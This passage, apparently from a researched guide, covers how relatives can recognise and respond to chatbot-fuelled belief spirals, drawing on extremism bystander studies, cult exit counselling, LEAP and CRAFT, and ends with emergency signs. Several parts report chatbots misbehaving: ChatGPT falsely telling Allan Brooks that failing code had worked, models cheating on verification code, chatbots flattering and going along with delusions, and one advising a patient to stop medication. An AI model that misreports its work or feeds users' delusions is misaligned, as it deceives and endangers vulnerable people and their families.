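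A claimed discovery is strong evidence of a spiral only if people outside spirals rarely make such claims. Suppose 700 of a million users are in a spiral, and one in ten of those 700 claims a scientific discovery. The one-in-ten rate is close to the 18 cases among Morrin and colleagues' 185 reports, but the other numbers here are invented. If one in 100,000 of the other users also claimed a discovery, that would add about ten claimants, and 70 of the 80, or 88%, would be in a spiral. If better AI made such claims ten times as common among the other users, about 100 of them would claim a discovery, and only 70 of 170 claimants, or 41%, would be in a spiral.

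The other claimants would include people who had solved something and people who had made an honest mistake. But the rest of Brooks's behaviour would be just as worrying today, even though AI has improved. He was convinced that a black van was coming for him and had begun peeking through his curtains before going outside.

### How to test a claimed discovery

A good test could prove the claim wrong and does not rely on the chatbot's word. Brooks believed he could break modern encryption, so a friend could have encrypted a short message with standard software, kept the key, and asked him to read it. According to Milton, the only expert who answered Brooks's many messages sent him puzzles to crack with his theory, but then stopped replying.

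Someone else should run any code on their own computer, preferably on a problem with a known answer. ChatGPT first wrote real programs for Brooks, but when they made little progress, it falsely reported that they had worked. Tao, who looked at the material for the New York Times, said that a language model asked for code to verify something will often cheat. He also saw a warning sign in the writing, which blurred the precise meanings of mathematical terms with their everyday ones. A friend without mathematical training would probably miss that, so a written proof needs a specialist or a proof-checking program such as Lean. If a program is used, someone still has to confirm that it checked the same statement the person claims to have proved.

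Outside programmers ended the spiral of Joe Alary, a Toronto man in his fifties. He believed that he was building a caring AI companion and was close to a grand theory of physics. He had spent more than $25,000 on equipment. Milton reports that he hired the programmers to build an interface for the companion, and they found meaningless blocks of pseudo-code in his work. He had also been overwriting each day's version with the next.

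A second chatbot can help, but its answer depends heavily on how it is asked. Brooks first asked Google's Gemini about his theory in a leading way, and it replied that, if the theory were viable, his mind would be almost unprecedented in human history. A week later he described the scenario neutrally in a new chat, and Gemini put the chance that it was true at close to zero. New York Times journalists also had Gemini and Claude continue Brooks's ChatGPT conversation from the middle, and both went along with the story. It is therefore better to start a fresh chat, with memory of earlier conversations switched off, and ask for the first error in the work instead of asking how important it is.

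Gemini's answer to Brooks was correct, but it was based on how unlikely the story sounded, not on a check of his formulas. By the same reasoning, a chatbot might have dismissed the Jacobian counterexample, even though a few lines of algebra could confirm it.

The result of a test is better evidence about the claim than about the person's health. Someone who is manic can crack a real cipher, and plenty of healthy people have been sure of a proof that turned out to be wrong. The person's reaction to a failed test is better evidence about their health, especially if they agreed beforehand what would count as failure. Brooks spent about half an hour passing messages between the two chatbots and then accepted that his discovery was false. Someone who decides that the tester is jealous, or that the government has tampered with the file, is much more concerning.

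Many spirals involve no testable claims. Brooks told Harrison Dupré that spiritual and conspiratorial delusions are much harder to break than scientific ones, because religion is already a matter of personal belief. If a woman believes that a spirit speaks to her through ChatGPT, her husband has no code to run and no proof to send to a mathematician. He can only judge by how she sleeps, eats, works and treats the people around her.

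## Why people who notice often stay silent: evidence from violent extremism

People who notice that something is wrong with a friend do not always act. Louis knew that Allan Brooks had an unhealthy obsession, but he followed it like a television series. Nobody appears to have asked the close contacts of people in belief spirals why they hesitated, but researchers on violent extremism have been studying a similar question since about 2015. The first people to suspect that someone is planning an attack are often friends or relatives, whom these researchers call intimate bystanders.

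Most reported spirals involve no violence, so the comparison with violent extremism is between the bystanders, not the people they worry about. Whether a mother suspects that her son is planning an attack or that he is losing touch with reality, she may be wrong, and she may lose his trust if she tells someone.

### How often other people knew

In *Bombing Alone*, Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014) studied 119 lone-actor terrorists, people who had carried out or planned an attack without a group directing them. In 79% of cases, other people knew about the person's commitment to an extremist ideology. In 64%, family or friends knew that the person intended to take part in terrorism, and in 58%, someone else knew details of the preparations.

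A European study, *Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Ellis and Pantucci, 2016), found much lower figures. It searched a database of 120 cases for leakage, meaning any indication of extreme views or violent plans that an attacker gives to someone else, deliberately or not, and found it in 46% of them. Religiously inspired and right-wing attackers leaked about equally often, but friends or family received 45% of the religiously inspired attackers' leakage and only 18% of the right-wing attackers'. Right-wing attackers more often posted online. Assuming each attacker who leaked is counted once, friends or family heard something from about 21% of the religiously inspired attackers and 8% of the right-wing ones.

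Part of the gap between the two studies may come from missing information. Ellis and Pantucci relied on public reports, and a father who had heard his son talk about an attack may never have told a journalist. The studies also covered different people and measured slightly different things.

An FBI study of 52 lone offenders may help explain why such figures vary so much. According to WaterISAC's *FBI Report on Lone Offender Terrorism*, someone else knew about the offender's research, planning or preparation in only 25% of cases, but bystanders had expressed concern about the offender's behaviour in every case. Families of chatbot users are in a similar position when they can see that someone has stopped sleeping but have not read the chats.

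#### Why these figures cannot show how often a worried relative is right

All three studies start from people who attacked or planned to, so they leave out families who heard a son say something violent that he never acted on. Because attackers are so rare, most worried families could be wrong even if the families of most attackers could have known. Alarms about spirals have the same problem of positive predictive value.

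Researchers need a comparison group to address this. *The Base Rate Study* compared lone-actor terrorists with 2,108 members of the public and found that the terrorists were more likely to have criminal convictions and to be unemployed, among other differences. To make a similar comparison for leakage, researchers would have to ask ordinary families what alarming things they had heard from relatives who never hurt anyone.

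Figures from Prevent, the British government's programme for people at risk of being drawn into terrorism, cover only people whom others reported. According to the Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025), England and Wales had 8,778 referrals in the year to March 2025. Local panels took on 17% of them as cases. About half of all referrals led instead to another service, such as a school or the health service.

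A referral that a panel does not adopt is not necessarily a false alarm, since some of these people were already getting support and others were too dangerous for the programme. We can also learn little about relatives from the figures, because schools and the police made about two-thirds of the referrals. Thomas and Grossman (2020), in *Community reporting of terrorist involvement during COVID-19*, noted that very few referrals came directly from family and friends. In the latest year, referrals from friends and family fell by 7% while total referrals rose by 27%.

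The referrals to other services suggest that someone can be wrong about extremism and still right that a person needs help. A sister who suspects a belief spiral could likewise be wrong about the chatbot but right that her brother should see a doctor.

### What people did after they noticed

Silver, Simons and Craun (2018), in *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters*, examined the police files on 63 people who had carried out shootings in places such as schools, workplaces and houses of worship. On average, each had shown four or five worrying behaviours that others could observe. A spouse or partner was the most likely person to have noticed these behaviours in an adult, while schoolmates and teachers were more likely than family to have noticed them in a shooter under 18.

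In 83% of cases, at least one person who noticed spoke to the shooter directly. In 54%, at least one did nothing, and in 41%, at least one told the police. The percentages add up to more than 100 because several people could notice the same shooter and respond differently.

The FBI and the US National Counterterrorism Center reviewed 150 Sunni extremists whose cases had been through the courts. According to HSToday's *Top 5 Tips From the FBI*, at least one bystander noticed warning signs in 75% of the cases, and in more than half of those, the bystanders took no action.

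These studies probably make bystanders look more passive than they are. If a wife's call to the police stopped a shooting, her husband would not be among the 63 shooters. For the same reason, the studies cannot show how well reporting works. Reporting can fail. The teenager who murdered three girls in Southport, England, had been referred to counter-extremism programmes three times, according to *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs*.

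### Four sets of interviews

The most detailed evidence on why people hesitate comes from related studies in four countries. In each, researchers described an imaginary friend or relative who seemed to be moving towards violence and asked people what they would do. The first study took place in Australia in 2015 and is summarised by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. Thomas, Grossman and colleagues (2017) repeated it in Britain in *Community reporting thresholds*, with a deliberately large share of young adults and both white British and Muslim participants.

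Eisenman, Weine and colleagues carried out the American study, *Obstacles and facilitators to intimate bystanders reporting violent extremism or targeted violence* (2023), in California and Illinois. Their scenarios included Connor, a white supremacist targeting a religious building, and Sam, an aggrieved employee who was researching mass shootings at work. For the Canadian study, Sara Thompson and colleagues interviewed people in three cities that had experienced extremist violence. CNA's 2026 brief for practitioners, *Empowering Bystanders to Report Concerns About Violent Extremism*, summarises their results and adds advice but no new data.

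| Country | People interviewed | Whom they would turn to before the police | How they would want to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 33 community members and officials | Community intermediaries | Face to face |
| Britain | 48 community members and 18 professionals | Family, friends and trusted community figures | Face to face, to local police |
| United States | 123 community members | Family, friends and professionals, especially in mental health | By telephone or face to face |
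| Canada | 97 community members | Friends, relatives, counsellors and trusted community figures | Face to face or by telephone |

The results agree closely, but the studies are not fully independent. Michele Grossman worked on all four and Paul Thomas on three, and the later studies reused the approach of the first.

#### Care makes people want to act and afraid to

In all four countries, people said they would report someone mainly because they cared about that person and wanted to prevent harm. Many also felt a duty to protect the public. But caring about someone also made them afraid of what might happen if they reported them. One American participant worried that "blowing the whistle too early" could ruin a man's life if he had not been serious. Others feared that the police would shoot someone who was mentally unstable. Some expected to lose the friendship, and some feared that the person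 they reported would retaliate or attack sooner.

Several American participants said that the closer they were to the man, the harder they would try to help him without involving the authorities. Ellis and Pantucci describe earlier research suggesting that people who identify strongly with someone may also be less willing to see that person's behaviour as extreme. One 18-year-old said that even with all the signs in front of him, he "could be in denial as well." A wife or best friend may therefore have the most evidence and be the slowest to tell an outsider.

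The Australians described knowing that reporting was right but feeling that it was wrong. They expected to feel guilt, shame and a sense of betrayal. CREST's *Community reporting on terrorism* argues that this conflict distinguishes intimate bystanders from strangers who witness an emergency. A stranger may do nothing because they expect someone else to step in, whereas a brother has to consider how the rest of the family will treat him afterwards.

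#### The police as a last resort

Nearly all the British participants would first try to dissuade the person themselves, or ask others close to the person to intervene. They would go to the police only after that, and often reluctantly. The Americans described similar steps. Most would search online and talk to a trusted friend or relative, and many would confront the man or consult a professional such as a therapist or faith leader.

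Eisenman and colleagues asked participants how comfortable they would be sharing their concerns with different people, on a scale from 1 (most comfortable) to 10. Mental health professionals averaged 2.9, friends 3.8 and relatives 4.1. Black participants were especially comfortable with mental health professionals, at 1.3. The police averaged 3.6 among white participants and 4.6 among the others.

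Nearly everyone said they would eventually involve the police if they thought the threat was serious, but they found it hard to say when. One man asked, "What if I'm wrong?" People often waited for something concrete, such as a plan or a date.

Many also did not know whom to call. The Australian study described a "leaky pipeline", in which someone who makes a first, tentative report is passed between agencies or phone lines until they give up. Cilke and Rowe, in *Bystander Reporting Helps Prevent Mass Violence*, argue that bystanders often keep quiet because they expect the authorities to be unreceptive or unhelpful.

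#### A human being who calls back

People in all four countries wanted to speak to a person. The British participants wanted to see how the officer reacted before deciding how much more to say, and most thought a telephone hotline was suitable only for emergencies. The Americans were more willing to phone. The telephone was ranked first by 56% and a face-to-face meeting by 54%, with some ranking the two equally. Only 17% ranked a website first, and 15% an app. Several feared that nobody would read an online report. These interviews took place over Zoom during the pandemic, which may have made remote contact seem more normal.

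Most people also wanted to hear what happened next. The Canadians wanted to know whether they had done the right thing and whether anyone was taking the report seriously, and some expected to need counselling afterwards. In Britain, the professionals were less aware than the public of how much this mattered, and worried more that sharing information would breach confidentiality or damage an investigation.

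Participants were describing what they thought they would do. The researchers also gave every participant a description of a man showing signs of planning violence, so participants had much less to notice for themselves. In real cases, the evidence usually arrives in pieces, and the police heard about only 41% of the shooters in the FBI study. The interviews are better evidence of what people fear than of how many would act.

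### What carries over to belief spirals

#### Most spirals involve no crime

The findings about the police apply least well to AI-induced belief spirals. A man who believes he has discovered a new physics has usually broken no law, so his wife need not fear that speaking up will give him a criminal record. But police may still get involved in a crisis, as they did when Etienne Brisson's mother called them about a relative. The American participants' fear that officers would hurt someone who was unwell then applies directly. Families may also fear that a doctor will have the person detained in hospital, which could feel like as great a betrayal as having them arrested.

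Without a crime, people also have one less reason to act. In the interviews, the duty to protect others often outweighed loyalty once the threat seemed real. In most spirals nobody else is in obvious danger, and there may be no equivalent of a planned attack date. A relative who waits for an unmistakable event may not act until the person is hospitalized. The extremism findings apply more directly when the person becomes suspicious of a family member or talks of violence.

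#### The first call is to a doctor

The American ratings are encouraging because participants felt more comfortable telling a mental health professional than any other outsider. The British evidence is less encouraging. In another summary of the British study, CREST reports that most younger participants were doubtful about confiding in a GP or health worker. But they were thinking about extremism, which few people regard as a medical problem, and they might feel differently about a friend who had not slept for four nights.

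Finding a sympathetic doctor may not be enough. American participants foresaw that the man might refuse treatment, and that cost and insurance could get in the way. People referred to Prevent often refuse support even when officials agree that there is a concern. Among those whose cases a panel had adopted and whose decision the Home Office had on record, 45% did not consent. Refusal may be at least as common among people in a spiral, who often see nothing wrong with themselves.

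The problem of calls for help that lead nowhere applies well to AI-induced belief spirals as well as to violent extremism, because research on first-episode psychosis in New Haven and London independently found much the same thing. A relative whose first call leads nowhere may reasonably conclude that the problem was not serious.

#### Relatives may not know that spirals exist

The biggest difference is probably that everyone has heard of terrorism, while a husband may never have heard that a chatbot can feed a delusion. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané divided helping in an emergency into five steps: noticing the event, recognising it as an emergency, taking responsibility, knowing how to help, and deciding to do it. The interview scenarios took people through the first step and much of the second. Dex and David both noticed that someone close to them had changed, but at first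 neither could tell what kind of problem it was.

Fear is therefore probably less important in belief spirals than the extremism research suggests, and ignorance more important. Some relatives who appear to stay silent may not realise they have anything to report. Searching online, which most of the Americans would have done early on, also helps less if someone doesn't know the chatbot is relevant. A woman who looks up her husband's sudden religious visions may find plenty about faith and schizophrenia but nothing about ChatGPT.

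CNA's advice on extremism seems even more useful for belief spirals. CNA recommends that public campaigns teach a wide range of warning signs, not only those of an imminent attack, and that advice and referrals be available to people who are worried but not ready to make a report. A similar service for spirals would let a father ask someone whether his daughter's behaviour sounded familiar, without first having to decide that she was ill.

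#### The findings that survive

Care as a motive and the fear of damaging the relationship should apply almost unchanged to AI-induced spirals, since neither depends on a crime. The fear may be even more realistic in a spiral. Brisson's relative quickly cut off nearly everyone, and a chatbot may agree that a doubting sister is jealous. A relative who stays quiet to avoid being shut out may be making a sensible short-term choice, but the belief may harden in the meantime.

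Friends and family worried about a belief spiral would probably also prefer to talk to a person, because they have much the same need to ask questions and find out whether they are being taken seriously. They would probably want to hear what happened next too, but this may be harder to arrange, since a doctor usually needs an adult patient's permission to discuss their treatment. Anonymity matters less, because CREST found that intimate bystanders mostly wanted confidentiality, and someone in a spiral could often guess who in the household had called the doctor.

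People who notice an AI-induced belief spiral are also likely to act in stages, which could be too slow. Someone who watches for a while, asks a friend, searches online and only then rings a doctor could easily take several weeks, whereas three of the six patients in the clinical case reports became visibly ill within about a week. Relatives may need to take some of these steps at the same time, particularly if the person has stopped sleeping.

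Talking to the person is usually one of the first stages, and it was the most common response in the FBI study. With a suspected belief spiral, it carries a risk that the extremism studies did not consider, because the user may repeat the conversation to the chatbot and ask for its response.

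## How to raise a concern and be heard

Families of cult members faced a similar problem long before chatbots, because a cult can also supply its members with answers to their parents' objections. The first popular solution was force, but it did enough damage that most people in the field gave it up. The advice that replaced it is close to what clinicians now suggest for belief spirals.

### From kidnapping to conversation

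In the early 1970s, some American parents began hiring "deprogrammers" to get their adult children out of new religious movements. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, describes the method as kidnapping members and holding them until they renounced their faith. The process could take days or weeks. Ted Patrick, the best-known deprogrammer, claimed in 1980 to have done more than 2,000 deprogrammings.

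The British sociologist Eileen Barker studied the Unification Church, whose members outsiders called Moonies. According to *The Unification Church* (Barker, 2018), parents were bewildered that their children would give up a promising future to raise money for a Korean evangelist and marry someone they had met only hours before. Brainwashing seemed the only possible explanation. Many people believed it was irresistible and irreversible, and if so, only force could undo it.

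Much of the public agreed, especially after more than 900 followers of Jim Jones died at Jonestown, Guyana, in November 1978. In a survey in Washington, DC, two months later, almost a third of respondents said they would be willing to see cult members forced to rejoin their families. The researchers had included a made-up group in the survey. One in ten respondents claimed to have heard of it, and over a quarter disliked it. A relative who has just read several alarming stories about chatbots could jump to conclusions in much the same way.

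Deprogramming often failed, and it could permanently alienate the person from the family. It also relied on parents to decide whose beliefs needed correcting. One couple hired deprogrammers because they objected to their 35-year-old daughter's political activism. She spent two weeks handcuffed to a bed, and her politics didn't change. Another couple hired them because their daughter was in a relationship with a woman.

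By the mid-1980s, many practitioners had concluded that talking to people who were free to leave worked at least as well as forcible deprogramming and was much less risky. Giambalvo's *From Deprogramming to Thought Reform Consultation* calls this voluntary approach exit counselling and uses "deprogramming" only for the involuntary kind. *Exit Counseling and the Decline of Deprogramming* reports that forcible extractions have almost disappeared in North America since the early 1990s, partly because of court decisions.

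An exit counsellor usually works with the family first and expects them to be on respectful terms with the person before any meeting. At the meeting, the counsellor explains who they are and offers information about the group.

The family's role is mostly to stay in touch and stay calm. ICSA Today, the magazine of the International Cultic Studies Association, advises relatives not to fight the group's ideology, and adds that this does not mean approving of it. The person should feel that coming home is always an option. Counsellors also teach families to plan their actions instead of reacting with outbursts, and to be content with small steps.

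Another article in ICSA Today advises families to learn about the group before criticising it, because the group will use their mistakes to make itself look legitimate. A father who wrongly tells his son that ChatGPT "just copies things off the internet" may likewise make the chatbot look more credible. ICSA's *Family Dynamics During a Cult Crisis* warns that if relatives call someone stupid and her group a cult, she may cut off contact. Telling someone "You've got AI psychosis" could easily have the same effect.

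### Most people left by themselves

This advice comes largely from counsellors' experience. It is hard to tell how much difference their work makes, because most recruits leave anyway.

Barker tested the idea of irresistible brainwashing at the Unification Church's residential weekend workshops. The church controlled almost everything there. Guests had little chance to talk to one another without a member present, and someone was likely to go with them even to the bathroom. If the environment alone could convert people, everyone who attended should have joined. Barker reports in *In God's Name* that 90% of the more than 1,000 people she studied did not, and that most of those who did join eventually left without outside intervention. About 8% of the guests joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4% were still members two years later. James Beckford, another sociologist, found that about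 three-quarters of British recruits left within a year.

Critics of the church replied that keeping almost 4% of people after one short workshop was remarkable. They pointed out that only about 1% of the audience at Billy Graham's Christian rallies came forward, and that those people then went home to their jobs and families. Both sides have a point, since the workshops failed with nearly everyone but still changed the lives of a few dozen people. Chatbots may be similar, since most heavy users never enter a spiral.

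So many recruits leave on their own that almost any intervention can look effective. If more than half leave within two years without counselling, a counsellor who sees half of their clients leave in that time has no evidence that the counselling helped. The same problem applies to anyone who claims to bring people out of belief spirals, and nobody knows how many spirals end without help.

People leave for many reasons that have little to do with their families. ICSA's *Wounded Faith* mentions growing disillusionment, small grievances against leaders, and quarrels within the group. Stuart Wright interviewed people who had left on their own and compared the process to divorce. A mother may therefore help most by still being on good terms with her daughter when disillusionment sets in.

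How people leave also seems to affect what they say afterwards. According to Barker's review, former members who had been deprogrammed condemned their groups considerably more than those who left on their own. In Wright's sample, 91% said they had taken part entirely voluntarily. Most published accounts of spirals come from people who joined a support group, went to hospital or sued a chatbot company. People who lost interest in a cosmic theory after three weeks might tell a milder story, but researchers have had little reason to interview them.

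### Brainwashing, and whether a chatbot resembles a cult

Psychologists and psychiatrists were more inclined to believe in brainwashing than sociologists, though each side had exceptions. The psychologist Margaret Singer, in *The process of brainwashing*, argues that the technique works by keeping people unaware that someone is leading them, step by step, to act against their own interests. Richardson, in *A critique of brainwashing claims*, is concerned that this idea had helped win multimillion-dollar judgments against new religions and limit religious freedom. Barker objects that the word mostly expresses dislike of a conversion without explaining how it happened. She adds that the theory's supporters had rarely studied current members and relied heavily on people who had been deprogrammed.

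The dispute over brainwashing is still unresolved. *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing* attributes this partly to imprecise use of the word, which some writers apply to a psychological condition and others to a social programme. The sociologists Benjamin Zablocki and Stephen Kent make a narrower and more plausible claim, that brainwashing is a way of keeping members rather than recruiting them. On this view, people may join freely and then find that they would lose too much by leaving.

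Barker describes a woman she calls Amy, who joined a spiritual movement through yoga classes and eventually went to prison for her part in an attempted hijacking. The movement separated her from her family and old friends until she believed she had nowhere else to go. If two members became too close, the leaders might send them to different parts of the world. When Amy expressed doubts, they told her not to intellectualise.

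A chatbot has no followers to enforce its views and no leader with a plan for the user. Most users still have their own home, job and bank account when a spiral begins, so leaving should be easier than it was for Amy. But they may have to give up feeling important and, in some cases, their only remaining confidant.

In other ways a chatbot has a stronger hold than a guru. Amy's guru almost certainly did not know she existed, and she built a relationship with him from pictures, stories and dreams. "At that time I'd have followed anyone who gave me attention," she told Barker. A chatbot gives attention at any hour and answers every objection. It also causes few of the petty grievances that drive people out of cults, because it does not have favourites or lose its temper.

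Chatbots often make claims about the outside world that turn out to be false. Allan Brooks wrote to government authorities about the dangers ChatGPT said he had uncovered, and he began to lose his certainty when nobody replied, according to Michigan Public. A friend who knows that someone is waiting for a reply, a patent or a predicted event can plan to be with them when it doesn't come.

Barker also mentions Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which a roomful of people deliberately gave the same wrong answer about the lengths of some lines, and many participants went along with them. When one other person gave the right answer, participants were far more likely to give it too. A chatbot is not a roomful of people, but the result offers some encouragement to a friend who disagrees calmly and stays around.

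The comparison with cults is least reliable when the person is ill. A family can reasonably wait a year for a healthy relative to lose interest in a religion, but waiting is not reasonable when the relative has been awake for four nights.

### Listening before disagreeing

In Scientific American, Hamilton Morrin advises families to be nonjudgmental, because a direct challenge can make someone defensive and distrustful. He also tells them not to endorse the belief, and to encourage breaks from the chatbot. Many relatives will find it hard to do all of this in one conversation.

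LEAP, which stands for listen, empathise, agree and partner, is a method for raising a concern and being heard. The clinical psychologist Xavier Amador, who has two close relatives with schizophrenia, developed it for talking to people who do not believe they are ill. Supporters in the Human Line Project's group also use it, according to The Hustle, which gives the first step as "learn" instead of "listen".

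Suppose a man believes that he and ChatGPT have discovered a new source of energy and that he has to warn the government about it. He complains to his sister that nobody in the family takes him seriously. She listens, then checks that she has understood, saying, "You've worked on this for weeks and you feel we've brushed you off. Is that right?" He says yes, and adds that he is scared of what will happen if nobody acts. She empathises with his fear without confirming that the danger is real, saying, "I'd be scared too, if I thought that." He admits he has been sleeping about three hours a night. This gives them something to agree on, and she says, "That sounds exhausting. We both want you to be able to think straight."

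She offers advice only after that, and she asks permission first. In an interview with HMP Global Learning Network, Amador phrases the request as "Can I make a suggestion?" She suggests that they see a doctor together about his sleep and that he leave his phone in the kitchen tonight. These are the first steps of a partnership, and he can accept both without giving up his theory.

He may ask her whether she believes him. She should not say yes, since he could take that back to ChatGPT as another endorsement. She could say, "I don't see it the way you do, but I can see how much it matters to you, and I'm worried about how little you're sleeping."

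An approach like this might suit belief spirals particularly well. If she attacks the physics, the chatbot can produce a page of physics in reply. If she says that he has slept three hours and she misses him, it has less to rebut, though it could still question her motives. The main risk is that someone trying to "agree" ends up agreeing with the delusion. Brooks's friends were warm and interested, and their enthusiasm encouraged him.

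#### How good the evidence is

The evidence for LEAP is limited. In Psychwire's *How to help someone come to terms with their illness*, Amador says that research and his 40 years of clinical work support it, but he runs the institute that teaches it. He co-authored a randomised trial, published in 2009, that tested LEAP as a psychotherapy for people with schizophrenia, which provides little evidence about how well it works when a family member uses it at home.

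*Family psychoeducation to support patients with psychotic illness* involved only 14 relatives, who attended nine weekly two-hour sessions by video. The sessions covered LEAP, a second set of techniques, and general teaching about psychosis. The study compared results before and after the course but had no control group, so it cannot show whether LEAP caused any improvement.

Motivational interviewing, a similar method, has slightly more evidence behind it. It helps people talk through their own mixed feelings about change. Kline, Thibeau and colleagues (2021), in *Motivational Interviewing for Loved Ones in Early Psychosis*, taught it to 31 parents whose children had early psychosis and were untreated or not properly engaged with treatment. In four sessions, the parents practised asking open questions, reflecting back what they had heard, and asking permission before giving advice. They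 also learned not to rush to fix or minimise problems.

Of the 28 parents who completed the follow-up survey, 25 had used the skills with their child. The study tested whether parents would take the course and like it, and did not report whether more of the children accepted treatment. Kline and colleagues cite one earlier study with a comparison group, in which young people whose parents had learned motivational interviewing used less cannabis and had milder symptoms over the next 15 months than those whose families received routine care.

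### What worked for the families of drinkers

The best evidence on persuading someone to accept help comes from research on alcohol. In a trial published in 1999, Miller, Meyers and Tonigan offered up to 12 hours of help to relatives and partners of drinkers who refused treatment, randomly assigning each relative or partner to one of three kinds of help. Psychiatric Times reports the six-month results.

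| Kind of help | What it asks of the family | Drinkers who entered treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Community reinforcement and family training (CRAFT) | Reward sobriety, stop accidentally rewarding drinking, and wait for a good moment to offer treatment | 64% |
| Johnson Institute intervention | Confront the drinker together at a planned meeting | 30% |
| Al-Anon facilitation | Look after themselves and accept that they cannot control the drinking | 13% |

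According to *The Community-Reinforcement Approach*, the successful CRAFT families needed only four or five sessions on average. Al-Anon's figure is low partly because it exists mainly to help relatives cope. The gap between CRAFT and the confrontational method is more informative, since both aimed to get the drinker into treatment.

CRAFT may work less well in ordinary clinics. *Primary Outcome from a cluster-randomized trial of three formats* tested it at 18 public treatment centres in Denmark. After three months, only 60% of the relatives in the trial were still in contact with the researchers. Among those who were and who had attended individual or group sessions, 29% said that the drinker had entered treatment. If none of the relatives who lost contact had succeeded, the figure would be nearer 17%. Three months is also shorter than the six in the American trial.

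A second analysis of the Danish data, *Potential factors affecting the impact of community reinforcement and family training*, looked at whether the drinkers knew their relatives were getting help. Those who had been told at the start had about 2.3 times the odds of entering treatment. Families who could be open about it may already have had better relationships. Still, the result is mildly reassuring for a wife who wonders whether she has to hide her appointments.

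Nobody seems to have tried CRAFT with belief spirals, but its main ideas are easy to adapt. For example, a husband can be good company when his wife puts her phone away, and avoid long arguments about the chatbot, which give it more of the household's attention. He should not call her office with excuses when she has been up all night. He can also find a doctor with available appointments ahead of time, so that he is ready when she says she is worn out.

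The biggest difference is that drinkers usually know they drink, even if they deny it is a problem. A woman who thinks she has been chosen to deliver a message may see nothing to treat. She is more likely to accept help for insomnia or stress, which she can feel.

### Talking about harm instead of truth

Palaniyappan and Krishnadas describe how the 19-year-old's clinical team talked with him about his relationship with the chatbot, Noah, and pointed to specific damage instead of debating whether Noah was right. The team told him they were concerned that "Noah's advice to stop medication has put your health at risk". He could keep his good opinion of Noah and still accept that one piece of advice had harmed him.

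The team also explained sycophancy to him in weekly 45-minute sessions over four weeks. They wrote a safety plan with him, under which he would delete his chat history, switch off the chatbot's memory and use the chatbot only for short, supervised tasks. Under the same plan, a face-to-face group for people with social anxiety would become his main source of support.

Amador might have advised against some of this, since he told Psychwire that people come to accept treatment through relationships in which they feel heard, and that these relationships don't involve education. But the disagreement may be mostly about timing. Amador also thinks people become interested in other views once they feel heard, and the patient had already got on very well with a peer-support worker before anyone explained how chatbots work. A relative who starts with a lecture on sycophancy would be trying to educate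 the person before they feel heard.

The patient's improvement closely tracked how consistently he took his new antipsychotic injections, so the medication may explain most of it. The safety plan is still a useful model for families, particularly because it gave him other people to talk to as well as reducing his time with Noah.

### The Human Line Project's support group

The best-known support group for spirals began in 2025 as a Reddit chat among four people, including Brooks and Dex. It now runs on Discord, a chat service, under Etienne Brisson's Human Line Project. Michigan Public recently reported that the group has about 200 members, but The Hustle put the number at about 400. The Hustle also reported that the group holds four video meetings a week, with about 20 people at each.

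At first, almost anyone could join the group. Some people still deep in a spiral posted long, often chatbot-written messages about their delusions, or argued that their discoveries were real. Harrison Dupré reports that moderators now meet applicants on a video call before admitting them. New members then write an introduction, and many quickly see how closely their story resembles everyone else's. Some only read, or attend meetings with their camera and microphone off.

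Families have their own channel because people who have recently come out of a spiral often want to go over what they believed, and some still talk about their chatbot with reverence. That can be very painful for someone whose wife has left or whose son is missing. The two groups still share most channels and one weekly call so they can learn from each other. Dex says he now understands how important and closely listened to people feel in a spiral, but this makes him wonder whether he failed to make his wife feel that way.

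Brisson and Brooks say they have had most success with people who have already begun to doubt. Brisson compares persuading someone to getting them to recognise an abusive relationship, because nobody likes to admit that they have been manipulated. Some people join the group half-convinced, go back to the chatbot and return a few days later. The moderators follow up with them so they know they can come back.

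The group's moderators and members say it has kept several people from having a breakdown, but no outside researcher has counted how many people it helped or failed to help. People who already have doubts are the most likely to recover without help, so the group could look effective even if it made little difference. Brooks is suing OpenAI, and the Human Line Project works with lawyers on such cases, so both have an interest in how the public sees spirals.

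The benefit to families is easier to believe, because they can judge it themselves. Dex kept one mother company by text message at night while she sat at the top of the stairs and her son screamed in the basement. Marie, whose mother is attached to a chatbot, told Michigan Public that she no longer has to wonder whether her husband is tired of hearing about it. But Dex first came to the group hoping that other people's stories would reveal a way to reach his wife, and he has given up that hope.

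### When to get urgent help

Patience and good listening are the wrong response to an emergency. The signs below come from the cases already described and from ordinary emergency practice, and they have not been tested as a guideline for belief spirals.

| What a close contact sees | What to do |
|---|---|
| Talk of suicide | Stay with the person if it is safe, and call emergency services if the danger is immediate. In the United States, call or text 988, the suicide and crisis line |
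| Threats of violence, or a belief that someone in the household is spying or plotting | Call emergency services about any threat. Anyone under suspicion should get to a safe place and should not stay to argue |
| Several nights with almost no sleep, especially with fast speech or new grandiose beliefs | Go to an emergency department the same day |
| Confusion, fever or recent drug use alongside strange beliefs | Go to an emergency department, because the cause may be physical |
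| Not eating or drinking | Get medical help the same day |
| Stopping prescribed medication because of a chatbot | Ring the prescriber or a pharmacist the same day, since stopping some drugs suddenly is dangerous |

A caller should describe what has happened in plain terms. "He has slept about five hours in six days and thinks his brain has been rewired" is more useful than "He has AI psychosis", a term the person answering may not know. If the police may come, the caller should say at once that this is a medical emergency and whether there are any weapons in the house. Some areas can send mental health staff instead of officers, or alongside them, and the caller can ask for this.

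### If the person refuses

An adult who is not in immediate danger can usually refuse to see a doctor, and going to hospital does not guarantee treatment, as the father in the Dartmouth case found.

A relative can contact the person's doctor, who may be unable to discuss the patient but can usually listen. A short letter with dates will be easier to act on than a general worry. It might record when the person stopped sleeping, which days of work they missed, how much money they have spent and what they have said about medication. Anyone to whom the person willingly shows the chats can ask to keep a copy. Secretly going through the person's phone is riskier, because if they already suspect the family, it would give them a real reason to.

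If things get worse, the family should ask for another assessment, even if the last one led to no action. They can agree in advance who will make the call, who will look after any children and which changes would make them act. Planning ahead also makes it harder for the household to get used to each new problem.

Meanwhile, ordinary contact is worth keeping up. Meals, walks and errands give the user some time away from the chatbot and a reason to trust whoever suggested them. One relative could choose never to bring up the belief, so that the user always has someone who is easy to call. If the user mentions that the chatbot got something wrong, or that nobody has answered their emails, that relative can ask what the user makes of it and let them talk.

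Relatives may need help too. In Kline and colleagues' study, 14 of the 31 parents had an adjustment disorder (a marked stress reaction) brought on by their child's illness. A father in that state will find it much harder to listen calmly to a theory he has heard many times, so he has good reason to see a counsellor even if his son won't.

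## How chatbot alerts to a trusted person work

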